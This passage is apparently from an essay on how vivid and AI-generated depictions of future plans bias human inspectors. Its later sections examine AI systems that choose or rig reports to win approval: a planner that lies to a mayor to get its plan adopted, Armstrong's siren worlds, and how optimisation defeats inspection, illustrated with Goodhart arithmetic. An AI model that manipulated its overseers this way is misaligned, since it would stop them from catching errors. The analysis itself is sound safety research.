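In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Half judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half judged the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. That July, the researchers put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts and many used to working with scenarios. The averages below are geometric means, which suit estimates that range from tiny fractions of a percent to 50%.

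| Outcome in 1983 | Who judged it | Outcome alone | Added cause | Outcome with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood drowning over 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| US and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

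The estimates in the second row are inconsistent. Out of 10,000 equally likely versions of 1983, one group of forecasters expected a suspension of relations in 14, while the other expected an invasion of Poland followed by a suspension in 47. All 47 include a suspension, so the first number should have been at least 47, and higher if relations could also have been suspended over something other than Poland.

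Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual contradicted himself, and one could object that the second group's higher number was partly reasonable. The first group may not have thought of Poland, while the scenario showed the second group a realistic path to a break in relations. By the informational benchmark, that would be something like new information and would justify some of the increase. The mistake would then be the first group's failure to imagine that path.

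The objection is reasonable, and it suggests that a good scenario can correct an estimate that was too low. It is less convincing when the same person sees both statements. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 undergraduates about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey of men in British Columbia, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. 58% wrongly chose the second, though they did not need to be reminded that some men are over 55. When the question instead paired Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr G., the error rate fell to 29%. The error came mostly from the link between age and heart attacks, which made the two facts seem to belong together.

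Some psychologists answer that people in such experiments are interpreting ordinary language sensibly. "Probable" can mean "plausible", and someone shown both statements may take the shorter one to mean a heart attack in a younger man. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that the second explanation doesn't apply to the Poland experiment, since a forecaster who sees only "suspension" has no reason to read it as "suspension but no invasion". A sceptic could still use the information objection against one design and the language objection against the other, but that seems strained when both designs produce the same error.

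Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they built their problems to provoke the error, so the percentages don't measure how often people make it in ordinary life. Small changes to the question also made the error much less common. In one version of the health survey that asked for percentages, 65% of students gave the narrower group a higher figure than the broader one. When the question described 100 men and asked how many fell into each group, 25% made the error. That fell to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55.

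Those remedies work when the inspector knows which broader event to compare with the scenario. But Tversky and Kahneman noted that people judge one target at a time and rarely see the comparison. An inspector who watches a film about the town in 2060, for example, has no less detailed version to compare it with.

A depicted future also becomes less likely with each development it depends on. If it depends on ten, each 90% likely given the ones before it, all ten will happen only 35% of the time. The sequence may well seem more likely than that, because the viewer sees each step follow sensibly from the last. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios favour a plan's success over its failure for this reason. In this example, success is a single story with likely steps, while the 65% chance of failure is spread over many stories, each of which would look far-fetched on film. A presenter could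 therefore show the inspector the most likely future and still leave her badly overconfident that it will happen.

### The elusive vividness effect

The advantage of a lively presentation over a dull one may be less general than these results suggest. In *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect*, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson (1982) reviewed the laboratory studies and found little sign of such an advantage. Messages in concrete, colourful language generally persuaded people no better than dull versions with the same content, and adding pictures generally didn't help either. Case histories did tend to outweigh statistics, but that might be because people make poor use of statistics, not because case histories are vivid.

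Taylor and Thompson suspected that laboratory conditions partly explained why experiments had found so little effect from vividness. A participant with only one message and nothing else to do will read it even if it is dull. Vividness might matter more when several things compete for attention, because people would look at the vivid one and neglect the rest. An inspector with a six-minute film and a 900-page forecast is in a situation much like that.

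Collins, Taylor and colleagues (1988) found in *The Vividness Effect* that colourful messages didn't change attitudes more than pallid ones, but that people expected them to persuade others more. That expectation helps explain why the belief in vividness persists. So the intuition that a vivid depiction would sway an inspector is weak evidence that it would.

Vividness can even make a message less persuasive. Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly (1993), in *Vividness Can Undermine the Persuasiveness of Messages*, found that vivid elements had this effect when people weren't concentrating on the message, apparently because the elements distracted them from the argument. The effect disappeared when the experimenters had people pay close attention. In *Figural Vividness and Persuasion*, Rosanna Guadagno, Kelton Rhoads and Brad Sagarin (2011) found that making the central point of a message vivid increased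 persuasion, while making the background vivid reduced it. A depiction that shows a street vividly but the plan for it dully may therefore not win the plan any support.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have found that whether stories or statistics persuade people more depends on the outcome measured and the circumstances. Simon Zebregs and colleagues (2015), in *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention*, found that statistics had more influence on people's beliefs and attitudes, while narratives had more influence on what they intended to do. Similarly, in the cable experiment, imagining changed what householders wanted but not their forecast of the market. Traci Freling and colleagues (2020), in *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts*, found that statistics were more persuasive than anecdotes overall,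 but that anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, for instance when a threat was severe, concerned health or affected them personally. A decision about humanity's future could meet all three conditions.

These findings are broadly compatible with the experiments on imagining. Carroll's students each concentrated on one outcome and neglected its rival, and the householders imagined themselves in the scene. In a typical vividness experiment, by contrast, both groups get the same argument, and only the style of the wording differs. Vividness may matter when it changes which possibility people think about, or whether they see themselves in it, and matter little when it only embellishes a possibility they would have considered anyway.

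### From text to moving pictures

Colourful prose is a weak substitute for film. Chloe Wittenberg, Ben Tappin and colleagues (2021) tested actual video in *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text*. In two survey experiments, 7,609 Americans responded to persuasive messages drawn from a collection of 72 clips. For each message, the researchers randomly assigned people to watch the video, read a detailed transcript that described it, or receive neither.

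Wittenberg and colleagues measured separately whether people believed that the event in the clip had really happened and whether the message changed their attitudes or what they intended to do. Video had a clear advantage over text in making people believe the event had happened, but a much smaller one in changing attitudes or intentions. For attitudes and engagement, moving from text to video made about as much difference as moving from nothing to text, or less. The pattern held across messages and groups of respondents.

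This comparison of videos with transcripts is the best evidence against the fear that video overwhelms judgement, but it has two limits when applied to depicted futures. The transcripts were detailed, so readers got most of what viewers got, whereas a presenter might film one plan and summarise the other in a line. The subjects were also mostly familiar political ones, on which people already had opinions and could picture things for themselves. The finding that people believed video more than text is also hard to apply to depicted futures. People have some reason to trust a video as a record that something happened, because a camera usually had to be there. A generated scene from 2060 records nothing, so an inspector who trusts it even partly as footage is making a mistake.

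Courtrooms come closer to an inspection, because a jury has to reach a verdict about an event it didn't see, and one side may offer a computer animation of that event. Psychologists have tested how watching these animations affects jurors.

In *Computer-Animated Displays and the Jury*, Saul Kassin and Meghan Dunn (1997) reported two experiments with a trial over whether a man who fell to his death from a building had slipped or jumped. The body lay 5 to 10 feet from the building in some versions of the case, which was consistent with slipping, and 20 to 25 feet away in others, which was consistent with jumping. Some mock jurors only heard testimony about the fall, while others also saw an animation.

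Jurors who saw a neutral animation of the fall gave verdicts more consistent with where the body had landed than jurors who only heard the testimony. When the animation depicted one party's theory of the fall, jurors reached judgements that contradicted the physical evidence, even though they too had been told where the body landed.

The neutral animation helped jurors use a fact they had otherwise underused, because distances in feet mean little to most people until they see a body fall. A developer who banned animation from inspections because of the partisan result would lose that benefit. But an ordinary presenter, a party to a lawsuit with one simple story to tell, was enough to cause the harm in the partisan version.

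Later work suggests that the effect depends on the case. Dunn, Peter Salovey and Neal Feigenson (2006), in *The Jury Persuaded (and Not)*, compared animations with diagrams in two mock trials, one about a plane crash and one about a car accident. Animation influenced verdicts in the plane case but not in the car case. They suggested this was because most jurors are familiar with car accidents and can imagine one unfolding from a diagram, while few can do the same for a plane crash.

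Two cases can't establish this explanation, since a plane crash and a car accident differ in many other ways. But it agrees with what Petrova and Cialdini found about products, where it mattered whether people could form the image for themselves. If it is right, rendering will most influence how inspectors judge the futures they are least able to picture on their own. The mayor deciding whether to move her town inland has at least seen other inland towns, whereas nobody has seen a society run by machines more capable than people.

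### AI-made images and video

Computer animation in the 1990s required specialists and money. Generative models now produce photorealistic scenes on request, and recent experiments have tested how these scenes affect people. Most of the experiments concern depictions of the past or present, because researchers have worried mainly about fakes.

In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2025), Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a set of photographs, gave them an unrelated task, and then showed them a second set. One group of 50 saw the same photographs again. Other groups saw AI-edited versions, or AI-generated videos based on either the originals or the edited versions. Everyone then answered questions about the first set. People who had seen videos of edited photographs reported 2.05 times as many false memories as those who had seen the originals twice, and were 1.19 times as confident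 in them.

The generated video altered viewers' memories of real photographs they had seen minutes earlier. Nobody has memories of 2060 for a depiction to alter, but there is still a risk that people lose track of where an image came from. An inspector who spends a morning with a depiction and an afternoon with a written forecast might argue the next day from something that appeared only in the depiction, while believing that the forecast supported it.

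Labelling a video as fake doesn't always stop it from influencing people. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) tested such warnings in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*. In three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, people watched a deepfake (an AI-made video of someone doing or saying something they never did or said) in which a person appeared to confess to a crime or a moral transgression. Some participants first read a warning that the video was fake. Most of those who had been warned still relied on the confession when they answered questions about the person's guilt. This was true even of participants who said they believed the warning.

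Clark and Lewandowsky note that the framing of the task may explain some of this. If an experimenter shows someone a confession and then asks about guilt, the person may reasonably suppose that they are meant to take the confession into account. But the same could happen in an inspection, where people see the depiction as part of an official procedure and are then asked whether to approve the plan. Anyone who inspects a depiction of a future already has the equivalent of that warning, since they know the events haven't happened. The experiments suggest that knowing this doesn't stop people from using what they saw.

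However, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, found that deepfake videos of an invented political scandal did convince people, but no more often than the same scandal did in text or audio. Together with Wittenberg and colleagues' results, this suggests that much of the danger comes from the content, which a presenter could deliver in words.

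### How large is the effect for a long-range future?

These experiments measured different things, so no single figure covers them. Turning text into video changes attitudes slightly when people already know the subject and both versions hold their attention. The effects are larger when people dwell on one outcome without considering an alternative, when they imagine themselves in the scene, or when a rendering shows them something they couldn't have pictured on their own. In the cable study, subscriptions more than doubled, though the sample was small. The Poland scenario more than tripled an estimate, but the increase was only a third of a percentage point.

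Even a slight effect can matter when the verdict is yes or no. In the earlier example of 100 plans, the inspector approved at 50% confidence, and selection alone was enough to get 30 bad plans approved along with the 30 good ones. Suppose good rendering adds 5 percentage points to her confidence. She will then approve when the evidence justifies only 45%, and the presenter can get 36 bad plans approved.

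The 5 points are invented, and no experiment described here measured the real number. The closest this literature comes to a long-range depiction is a picture of oneself in old age, though everyone has already seen other people grow old. Hal Hershfield and colleagues (2011), in *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self*, had people meet an aged version of themselves in virtual reality and then divide an imaginary $1,000. They put an average of $172 into a retirement account, compared with $80 for people who had met a version of themselves at their present age. That may have been an improvement if they would otherwise have saved too little.

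A future for a whole society would be less familiar than this, which should make vividness matter more, but also less personal, which should make it matter less. An inspector might spend weeks inside a simulation instead of minutes with a clip, and either get used to it or come to feel at home there. She might also ask to see other parts of it. The experiments used fixed materials that people had made or chosen in advance, so they can't show what would happen with images optimised against a particular viewer's perception.

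Researchers can measure how much further a film about 2080 moves people than a page of text with the same content. They would still have to argue about which group ended up closer to the truth, because nobody knows yet what 2080 will be like. This wasn't a problem for Sinclair and colleagues, who could give their participants the local infection rate, or for Kassin and Dunn, who could decide where the body had landed.

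## What happens when depictions are selected for their effect on the inspector?

An AI system could make thousands of depictions, predict how a particular inspector would react to each, and show her only the one with the best predicted reaction. This can happen without anyone intending harm. A developer might reward the system whenever people accept its plans, or keep whichever version gets the most plans accepted. Both methods favor depictions that win approval, which depends on how good a future looks as well as how good it is.

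A 2012 argument about a supposedly harmless kind of AI showed how easily a system can end up selecting depictions for their effect on the inspector, even when its design is meant to prevent this.

### A system that only reports its plan

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought an AI would be much safer if it only gave people information. He made this case in a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype (GiveWell 2011). He reasoned that if someone can design a computer to calculate what the world will look like after different actions, they can also design it to report the results instead of acting on them. Karnofsky developed the idea in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group Yudkowsky had co-founded. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant passage.

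Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model of a tool, as opposed to an agent. It scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look again. Tools and agents both begin by calculating, from a fixed set of data, which action would do best on some measure. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what the action would probably lead to and which other actions scored well. The tool isn't instructed to maximise anything when it writes the summary, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick users into choosing an option, though it might misinterpret the question and rank the wrong one first.

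The cryptographer Wei Dai asked how a tool would summarise something more complicated than a route. It could give a score for each option, but that doesn't help a user who suspects the scores are wrong. It could describe the consequences in plain language, but if they include a society unlike any that has existed, writing the description takes a great deal of intelligence. The part of the system that does the writing wouldn't be a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it would hand over one summary without a scored list of alternatives or an account of how it had produced the summary.

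According to *Tools versus agents*, the top-ranked plan will be a series of steps such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician, or more likely a long sequence of typed commands, rather than an explicit "kill all humans". People could study the tool's suggestions, notice where it had misunderstood them, and rewire it until a good plan appeared near the top. That works only if they understand the options and can read the list safely. Rewiring is also a form of selection, because developers will stop at the first version whose top plan looks right to them. That version may be better at planning than the earlier ones, or only better at describing its plans.

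A tool also can't avoid selection by showing all its working. In his reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky gave the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. If a player asks why a certain pawn should move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Somebody or something has to reduce that to a size a person can read.

### Three goals for the report

Yudkowsky's main point was that cutting a forecast down to a description is itself an optimisation. To follow even a harmless-sounding instruction like "Describe the consequences to the user", a program needs some rule for choosing among all the descriptions it could give. A natural rule is to choose the one that leaves the user with the most accurate beliefs. The program would then have to model the user, predict what she would believe after each possible description, and compare those beliefs with its forecast.

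Yudkowsky took up an example from the online discussion that shows how this can fail. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that there is no way, that death is certain and near, and that its answer is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and dies by suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction of an early death correct.

The patient's belief matched reality because the report changed reality to fit. Forecasts for a whole town could do the same. If the mayor publishes a forecast that her town will empty within ten years, shops may close and families may leave until it does. A forecast of recovery might also have come true. When several forecasts would each come true once people had seen them, accuracy can't determine which one to show. The choice will depend on whatever else the system maximises, as it depended on the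 low cost of the "cure" in the patient's case.

Suppose the designers reward good outcomes instead. The system then has no reason to drive the patient to suicide, as long as its measure of a good outcome counts the death as bad. But its report no longer needs to be true. If the system calculates that moving the town inland is best, it will tell the mayor whatever gets the town moved. The deception benefits the town if the calculation is right, but if it is wrong, the mayor has lost her chance to notice the error, which was her reason for inspecting the plan.

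Rewarding the user's happiness fails more directly. Yudkowsky's example was a system that persuades its user to take drugs. A milder version would tell the mayor that the plan she already prefers is the best one, and she might stay happy with that answer until a flood exposed the plan's flaws.

Designers could combine the goals, and each would prevent some failures that the others allow. If a system is rewarded for good outcomes but must also leave the mayor with true beliefs about everything relevant, it can't simply lie to her. It still has to decide what is relevant, though, so it could mislead her through selection, as the presenter did by showing her three thriving households out of twelve.

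One commenter suggested taking the real user's reactions out of the calculation. The system would plan for an imaginary user who does whatever it recommends, then show the real user the instructions it would have given. The system would gain nothing by manipulating someone who already obeys, so the plan wouldn't contain any manipulation. Yudkowsky thought this was ingenious in a way, but asked how the system would report the actions and whether it would report its reasons too. The suggestion makes the planning safer but doesn't solve the problem Wei Dai raised about the summary.

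A rule against manipulation would need a definition that a machine could apply. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that the way people distinguish guidance from manipulation is deeply incoherent and depends on scientifically inaccurate intuitions about free will. On this view, developers can't get the definition by asking people to explain more carefully what they already mean by manipulation.

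### Does this cover only one kind of tool?

Another participant objected that Yudkowsky had picked out a small, dangerous part of a large range of possible tools. Yudkowsky was discussing systems able to do original computer science, whereas Google Maps already exists and doesn't manipulate drivers. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) similarly complained that studies of superintelligence typically assume a system that works like the mind of a rational agent pursuing a goal, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. Conclusions about such a system needn't apply to other kinds of software.

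A comment from the other side, in *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, argues that getting the mathematics right for a "tool" isn't much easier than for an agent, even though the word sounds safer. But it doesn't completely deny that tools may be safer.

The objection is right about Google Maps. Programmers designed its display in advance, and the route and travel time would look the same to a driver likely to reject them. A presenter could likewise give the mayor a fixed table of population, income and flood risk for every plan. The disagreement is over how much she could learn from such a table. Most drivers need little more than the time and distance, but a table can't convey what it would be like to live in an unfamiliar society, and people who want to know that will ask for something more flexible.

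When the format is flexible, how the system learned to use it matters. A language model trained by RLHF, even one described as a tool, has learned to summarise in ways that human raters like.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a search through possible futures could fool the people inspecting them even if no AI was trying to. He first considers a superintelligent AI that is trying to. It is secretly evil, but its builders have constrained it so well that it can do harm only through its choice of which future worlds to propose. People inspect each proposed world, and if they approve one, it comes about.

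Armstrong used the term "inspection criteria" for everything inspectors would bring to judging a world, including their values, the questions they would ask, the statistics they would summarise it with, how they would follow up a first impression, and any clever plan for finding out what is really happening. Even together, these criteria are far simpler than a universe. The system can therefore look for what Armstrong called a siren world, which satisfies every criterion and contains as much misery as possible in everything the criteria don't cover.

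Unlike an advertisement, the siren world he imagined at first seems complicated, wrong and rather frightening, with a hint of something worth investigating. When the inspector investigates, the world seems to confirm her half-formed ideas about a good life. Whenever she looks into a doubt, she finds another reason to approve. She could spend years there and feel that she was learning what she had valued all along. Her curiosity and patience, normally good qualities in an inspector, draw her further in.

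Armstrong then removed the AI from the scenario. If the AI could have designed such a world, that world was already possible, so a search through all possible worlds for the one that best satisfies the criteria might find it even if no one planted it.

Armstrong argued that the search can also select a second kind of bad world, which he called a marketing world. This is the world most persuasive to the inspector, and it may be terrible in every other respect, even if it conceals no deliberate evil. A good world may be less persuasive, because its people spend their time living rather than displaying their happiness to a possible observer. Marketing worlds would therefore remain a problem even if siren worlds were rare. Siren worlds might be far outnumbered by good worlds that also score well, since it is presumably easier to be happy than to hide misery behind an elaborate pretence of happiness.

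He illustrated this with two superintelligences competing for the higher score from an observer. One has a population of happy people whom it mostly leaves alone, and the other has puppets that can act out any feeling convincingly. Both know how the observer will score them. The puppeteer has the advantage, because puppets can put on any display that free people might, and many that free people wouldn't choose.

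Extra checks become part of what the search optimises for. Suppose a project filters worlds with a numerical summary, runs an automated audit on those that pass, and has a person look briefly at the result. The search will select the world that best satisfies all three checks together. Armstrong concluded that inspecting harder could not avoid the problem, since his inspection criteria already include every check that anyone adds.

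Armstrong's argument shows that the highest-scoring world need not be a good one, but not how bad it is likely to be, which depends on how scores relate to quality. A new check changes which worlds can score highest, and one that is hard to fake may eliminate most of the worlds whose people are puppets made to seem happy. Those worlds also have an advantage only if scores keep rising past anything real happiness can achieve. If people only have to seem content to earn the top score, free people and puppets can both earn it, and the outcome depends on how many worlds of each kind there are. Armstrong's own remedies, such as settling for an acceptable world or searching fewer of them, avoid the extreme scores.

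### The arithmetic of picking the winner

Suppose a system drafts 1,000 plans for the mayor's town and makes a depiction of each. Every plan has some quality, meaning how good life would actually be for the residents. Every depiction has some appeal, meaning anything that raises the mayor's rating without making the plan better. Her rating is the sum of the two:

score = quality + appeal

Each plan's quality and appeal are measured in points above or below an average of zero. Both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, with a spread (standard deviation) of 1, so about two-thirds of the plans are within 1 point of average quality. Quality and appeal are independent, so good plans are no more or less appealing than bad ones. The system shows the mayor the plan with the highest score.

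The winner scores about 4.6 on average, half from appeal and half from quality. Its quality of about 2.3 is much better than the average of 0 the mayor would get by drawing a plan at random, but worse than the 3.2 or so she would get if she could see quality directly and pick the best of the 1,000 plans.

Now suppose that the system gets better at film-making and the spread of appeal rises to 3. The winner scores about 10.2, but its quality is only about 1.0. The mayor's rating has more than doubled, and the plan she gets is less than half as good. Appeal takes so much of the score because each part contributes in proportion to the square of its spread, which makes the ratio nine to one. In general,

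quality of the winner = m × q² ÷ √(q² + a²)

where q is the spread of quality, a is the spread of appeal, and m depends on the size of the search. For 1,000 plans m is 3.24, and for a million it is 4.86. Under these assumptions, searching more plans always gives the mayor a better one on average, even when nearly all of its score is appeal. So it takes more than a persuasive presenter to make the search harmful.

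If the mayor knows the spreads, she can work out that a plan scoring 10.2 has an expected quality of about 1.0. This adjustment is the informational benchmark for this case, and it stops her from expecting too much. But it shrinks every score by the same factor, so the same plan still ranks first.

The formula also partly answers Armstrong on added checks. Suppose nine inspectors rate every depiction, each with a spread of appeal of 3, and what appeals to one is unrelated to what appeals to another. Their average rating has a spread of appeal of only 1, which brings the winner's quality back up to 2.3. The search still optimises against all nine, but a depiction that appeals to all of them is much rarer than one that appeals to a single person. The extra eight inspectors don't help if all nine respond to the same music.

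Selection misleads inspectors more when the 1,000 candidates are different renderings of one plan. Every candidate then has the same quality, so choosing the highest score selects only for appeal, which adds about 3.2 points if the spread of appeal is 1. A plan whose quality is 2 points below average then scores 1.2 and looks better than average. This situation may be the more common one, because officials often settle on a plan before they ask anyone to present it, and a capable system can easily render the same future again.

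### Heavy tails and trade-offs

The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proved that the law's force depends critically on the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal, especially on how often that discrepancy takes extreme values. In the mayor's case, the discrepancy is appeal.

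Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution but much more common in a heavy-tailed one. Height has a light tail and wealth has a heavy one, so nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult, but many people are ten times as rich.

Suppose again that quality and appeal both have a spread of 1, but that one depiction in 1,000 happens to contain something the mayor can't resist, which raises its score by 20 points. Any such depiction will beat all the ordinary ones, however good or bad its plan is. A search of 100 plans has about a 10% chance of including such a depiction, and the winning plan's quality averages 1.6. With 1,000 plans, the chance rises to 63% and the average quality falls to about 1.0, so the larger search gives the mayor a worse plan on average.

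The inspector should also read the scores differently, because in a case like this it is reasonable to distrust a future that looks too good. A score of 4 still suggests a quality of about 2, but a score of 20 suggests a quality of about 0, since she would almost never see a score that high unless the depiction exploited her weakness.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how the weak form gives way to the strong form as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's. The correlation between the measure and the goal under strong optimisation first fades towards zero, then turns negative, so that optimising further reduces the goal.

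If quality and appeal are independent, the winner's expected quality can't fall below average, however heavy the tail, because a better plan is always at least as likely to win as a worse one with the same appeal. At worst, the mayor's search does no better than picking a plan at random. She should expect a worse-than-average plan only if appeal comes at the expense of quality.

Quality and appeal often trade off against each other. If the town spends its money on a promenade that looks lovely on film, it has less to spend on drains. The table adds this trade-off to the earlier cases as a correlation of −0.5 between quality and appeal.

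| Assumptions | Winner's score, best of 1,000 | Appeal | Quality | Quality, best of a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both spreads 1, independent | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Appeal has spread 3, independent | 10.2 | 9.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Appeal has spread 3, traded off against quality | 8.6 | 9.2 | −0.6 | −0.9 |

In the last row, the mayor would do better to pick a plan at random, and a larger search makes things worse. This doesn't require a heavy tail, but it does require a strong enough trade-off. With normal distributions, selection does harm only if the correlation is below −q/a, which is −1/3 here. If both spreads were 1, only a perfect trade-off would cancel the benefit of searching.

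*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) combines the two problems by dropping the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. In one of its examples, the goal has a light tail, the discrepancy has a heavy one, and large discrepancies tend to accompany low values of the goal, which produces the strong form of the law. The goal falls faster when the discrepancy's tail is somewhat less heavy, because in that model a lighter tail makes a discrepancy of any given large size more unusual, and more unusual discrepancies go with lower values of the goal. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing both how often depictions are extremely appealing and what kind of plan those depictions belong to.

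### Which assumptions carry the conclusion?

Selecting for approval leads to bad futures only if appeal varies a lot compared with quality, and there are either heavy tails or a trade-off between appeal and quality. If people compare a few quite different plans in a fixed format, quality probably varies more than appeal, and choosing the plan they like best is sensible. That choice may be less reliable when a system can vary the rendering freely and test it against a model of the inspector, because appeal can then vary much more.

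That model will have errors too. The depiction with the highest predicted rating will rank first partly because the system has overestimated its effect, so the real mayor will tend to like it less than predicted. This wastes some of the search, which gives her some protection, but less if the system can first test depictions on thousands of similar people, as companies already do with versions of a web page.

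Nobody knows whether a small fraction of depictions appeal to people far more strongly than the rest. The vividness experiments can't settle this because they mostly measured the average effect of a few handmade messages. If one film in 10,000 could overwhelm a viewer, an experiment with 72 clips would almost certainly include no such film, while a system that tried 100,000 would probably find several.

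## Could an optimised depiction act as a superstimulus?

A search over depictions does the most damage if a few of them appeal to people far more strongly than anything ordinary does. Biologists have found a similar effect in herring gulls, which will retrieve an oversized egg to the nest instead of their own eggs if the colouring matches. The big egg is a superstimulus, an artificial stimulus that triggers a response more strongly than the natural stimulus the response evolved for. If people's sense of a good future works similarly, a system that tries enough depictions might find one that people like better than an honest depiction of any future they could have.

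### Gull chicks and the red rod

The classic experiments are by the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red patch on their parent's yellow bill, and in 1947 Tinbergen tested how the patch's presence, colour and position affected the pecking. In 1950, he and his colleague Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at the end than at the parent's bill, although the rod had no head and no yellow. Because of this result, Hailman included an extremely long, thin bill among the models he showed to a related species in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*.

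*Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) repeated the colour experiment and corrected it. According to a news report quoted in *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, a photo journal, Tinbergen's original method again made black more attractive than red, as he had first found. He had simplified his account over successive papers until red was the most attractive colour. When the team showed each colour equally often, which Tinbergen hadn't done, chicks did tend to peck more at red.

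Tinbergen seems to have been right about the birds, though his data hadn't shown it. The correction concerns the colour of the patch and doesn't affect the finding about the rod. It suggests that these preferences are delicate, since changing how often the chicks saw each colour was enough to reverse the ranking. It is also unclear why the rod succeeded. Later tests gave little support to Tinbergen and Perdeck's idea that it matched the angle at which a crouching chick first sees the bill.

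### Peak shift

One explanation, which psychologists call peak shift, comes from research on learning. An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus also responds to similar ones. If it has also learned not to respond to a second stimulus, it often responds most strongly to a stimulus that differs from the second one even more than the rewarded stimulus does. *Peak shift, prototypicality and aesthetic preference* discusses the example of a rat that is rewarded for responding to a rectangle but not to another shape, and then responds even more to a longer rectangle.

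A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a pigeon gets food for pecking at a line tilted by 30 degrees and nothing for pecking at one tilted by 20. Each lesson carries over to similar angles along a bell curve with a spread of 10 degrees, and the discouragement is half as strong as the encouragement. The response to a line tilted by x degrees is then

response = e^(−(x − 30)²/200) − ½ × e^(−(x − 20)²/200)

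The pigeon's response is strongest at about 33 degrees, an angle that has never earned it any food, because just past 30 degrees the encouragement falls less than the discouragement does. But the response at 33 degrees is only 6% stronger than at 30. At 40 degrees it is 23% weaker, and at 50 it has fallen by four-fifths.

Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed experiments on animals from insects to humans and found a similar pattern in learned and inherited responses. When a new stimulus rearranges the same amount of stimulation, the response peaks close to a stimulus the animal already knows, and the peak is not much stronger than the response to the familiar stimulus. When the stimulus becomes more intense, such as louder or brighter, the response often keeps rising and can be considerably stronger than the response to the familiar one. They found no difference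 in principle between peak shift and the biases that biologists call supernormal. Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, describe peak shift as a "directional, but limited" preference for unusual stimuli.

The mayor has learned what a good town looks like from the towns she has known. The pleasant ones had trees, clean streets and people chatting outside shops, and the unpleasant ones had boarded-up windows. She may therefore respond most warmly to a town slightly greener and friendlier than any she has visited. That extrapolation is usually sensible, just as it would be sensible for a gull to prefer the larger of two natural eggs if small eggs were less likely to hatch. It becomes a problem when someone can produce these signs without whatever they used to indicate.

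The size of the problem depends on which features of a depiction behave like loudness and which behave like tilt. If the mayor's approval keeps rising with the number of smiling faces, a presenter can keep adding faces. If it peaks a little beyond the friendliest street she has seen, extra faces raise her approval by a few per cent, then lower it as the street starts to look sinister. Nobody seems to have measured this for depicted futures. In the mayor's search through 1,000 plans, ordinary peak shift gives appeal a light tail, while a feature that behaves like intensity could give it a heavy one.

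Random exaggeration wouldn't help a presenter much in either case. Ghirlanda and Enquist point out in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* that most changes to a familiar stimulus weaken the response and only certain ones strengthen it. Finding the changes that strengthen it takes a search or a good model of the animal.

### Products designed to tempt

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, applied the idea to things people sell one another. A candy bar contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food hunter-gatherers could find. Taste was once a fairly reliable guide to what was healthy, but candy bars were never in what he called the "training dataset", so their taste doesn't indicate whether they are healthy. His other examples were online games, which a few people had played for days without rest until they died, and billboard models whose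 beauty comes from makeup, careful photography and retouching.

He also explained why nobody has to intend the harm. A company that makes its game 5% more addictive might take half of a competitor's customers, so each company has to keep up. No equally strong pressure makes candy healthier, because people can taste sweetness but not health. A presenter selected for approval is under the same one-sided pressure to improve whatever the mayor can see.

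The billboard is his closest example to a depicted future because it also shows something that doesn't exist. Real women look worse next to it, and an honest depiction of a good town might likewise look drab next to an optimised one. Superstimuli could also turn an inspector against a plan. An essay in The Scientist includes "diatribes about menacing enemies" among the supernormal stimuli that people make for themselves, and a presenter trying to get a plan rejected could exaggerate whatever frightens the inspector.

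These essays rely on examples. People buy candy and play games for many reasons, including price, boredom and friends who play, so we can't tell from the sales figures whether shoppers and gull chicks respond through the same mechanism.

### The cat with five eyes

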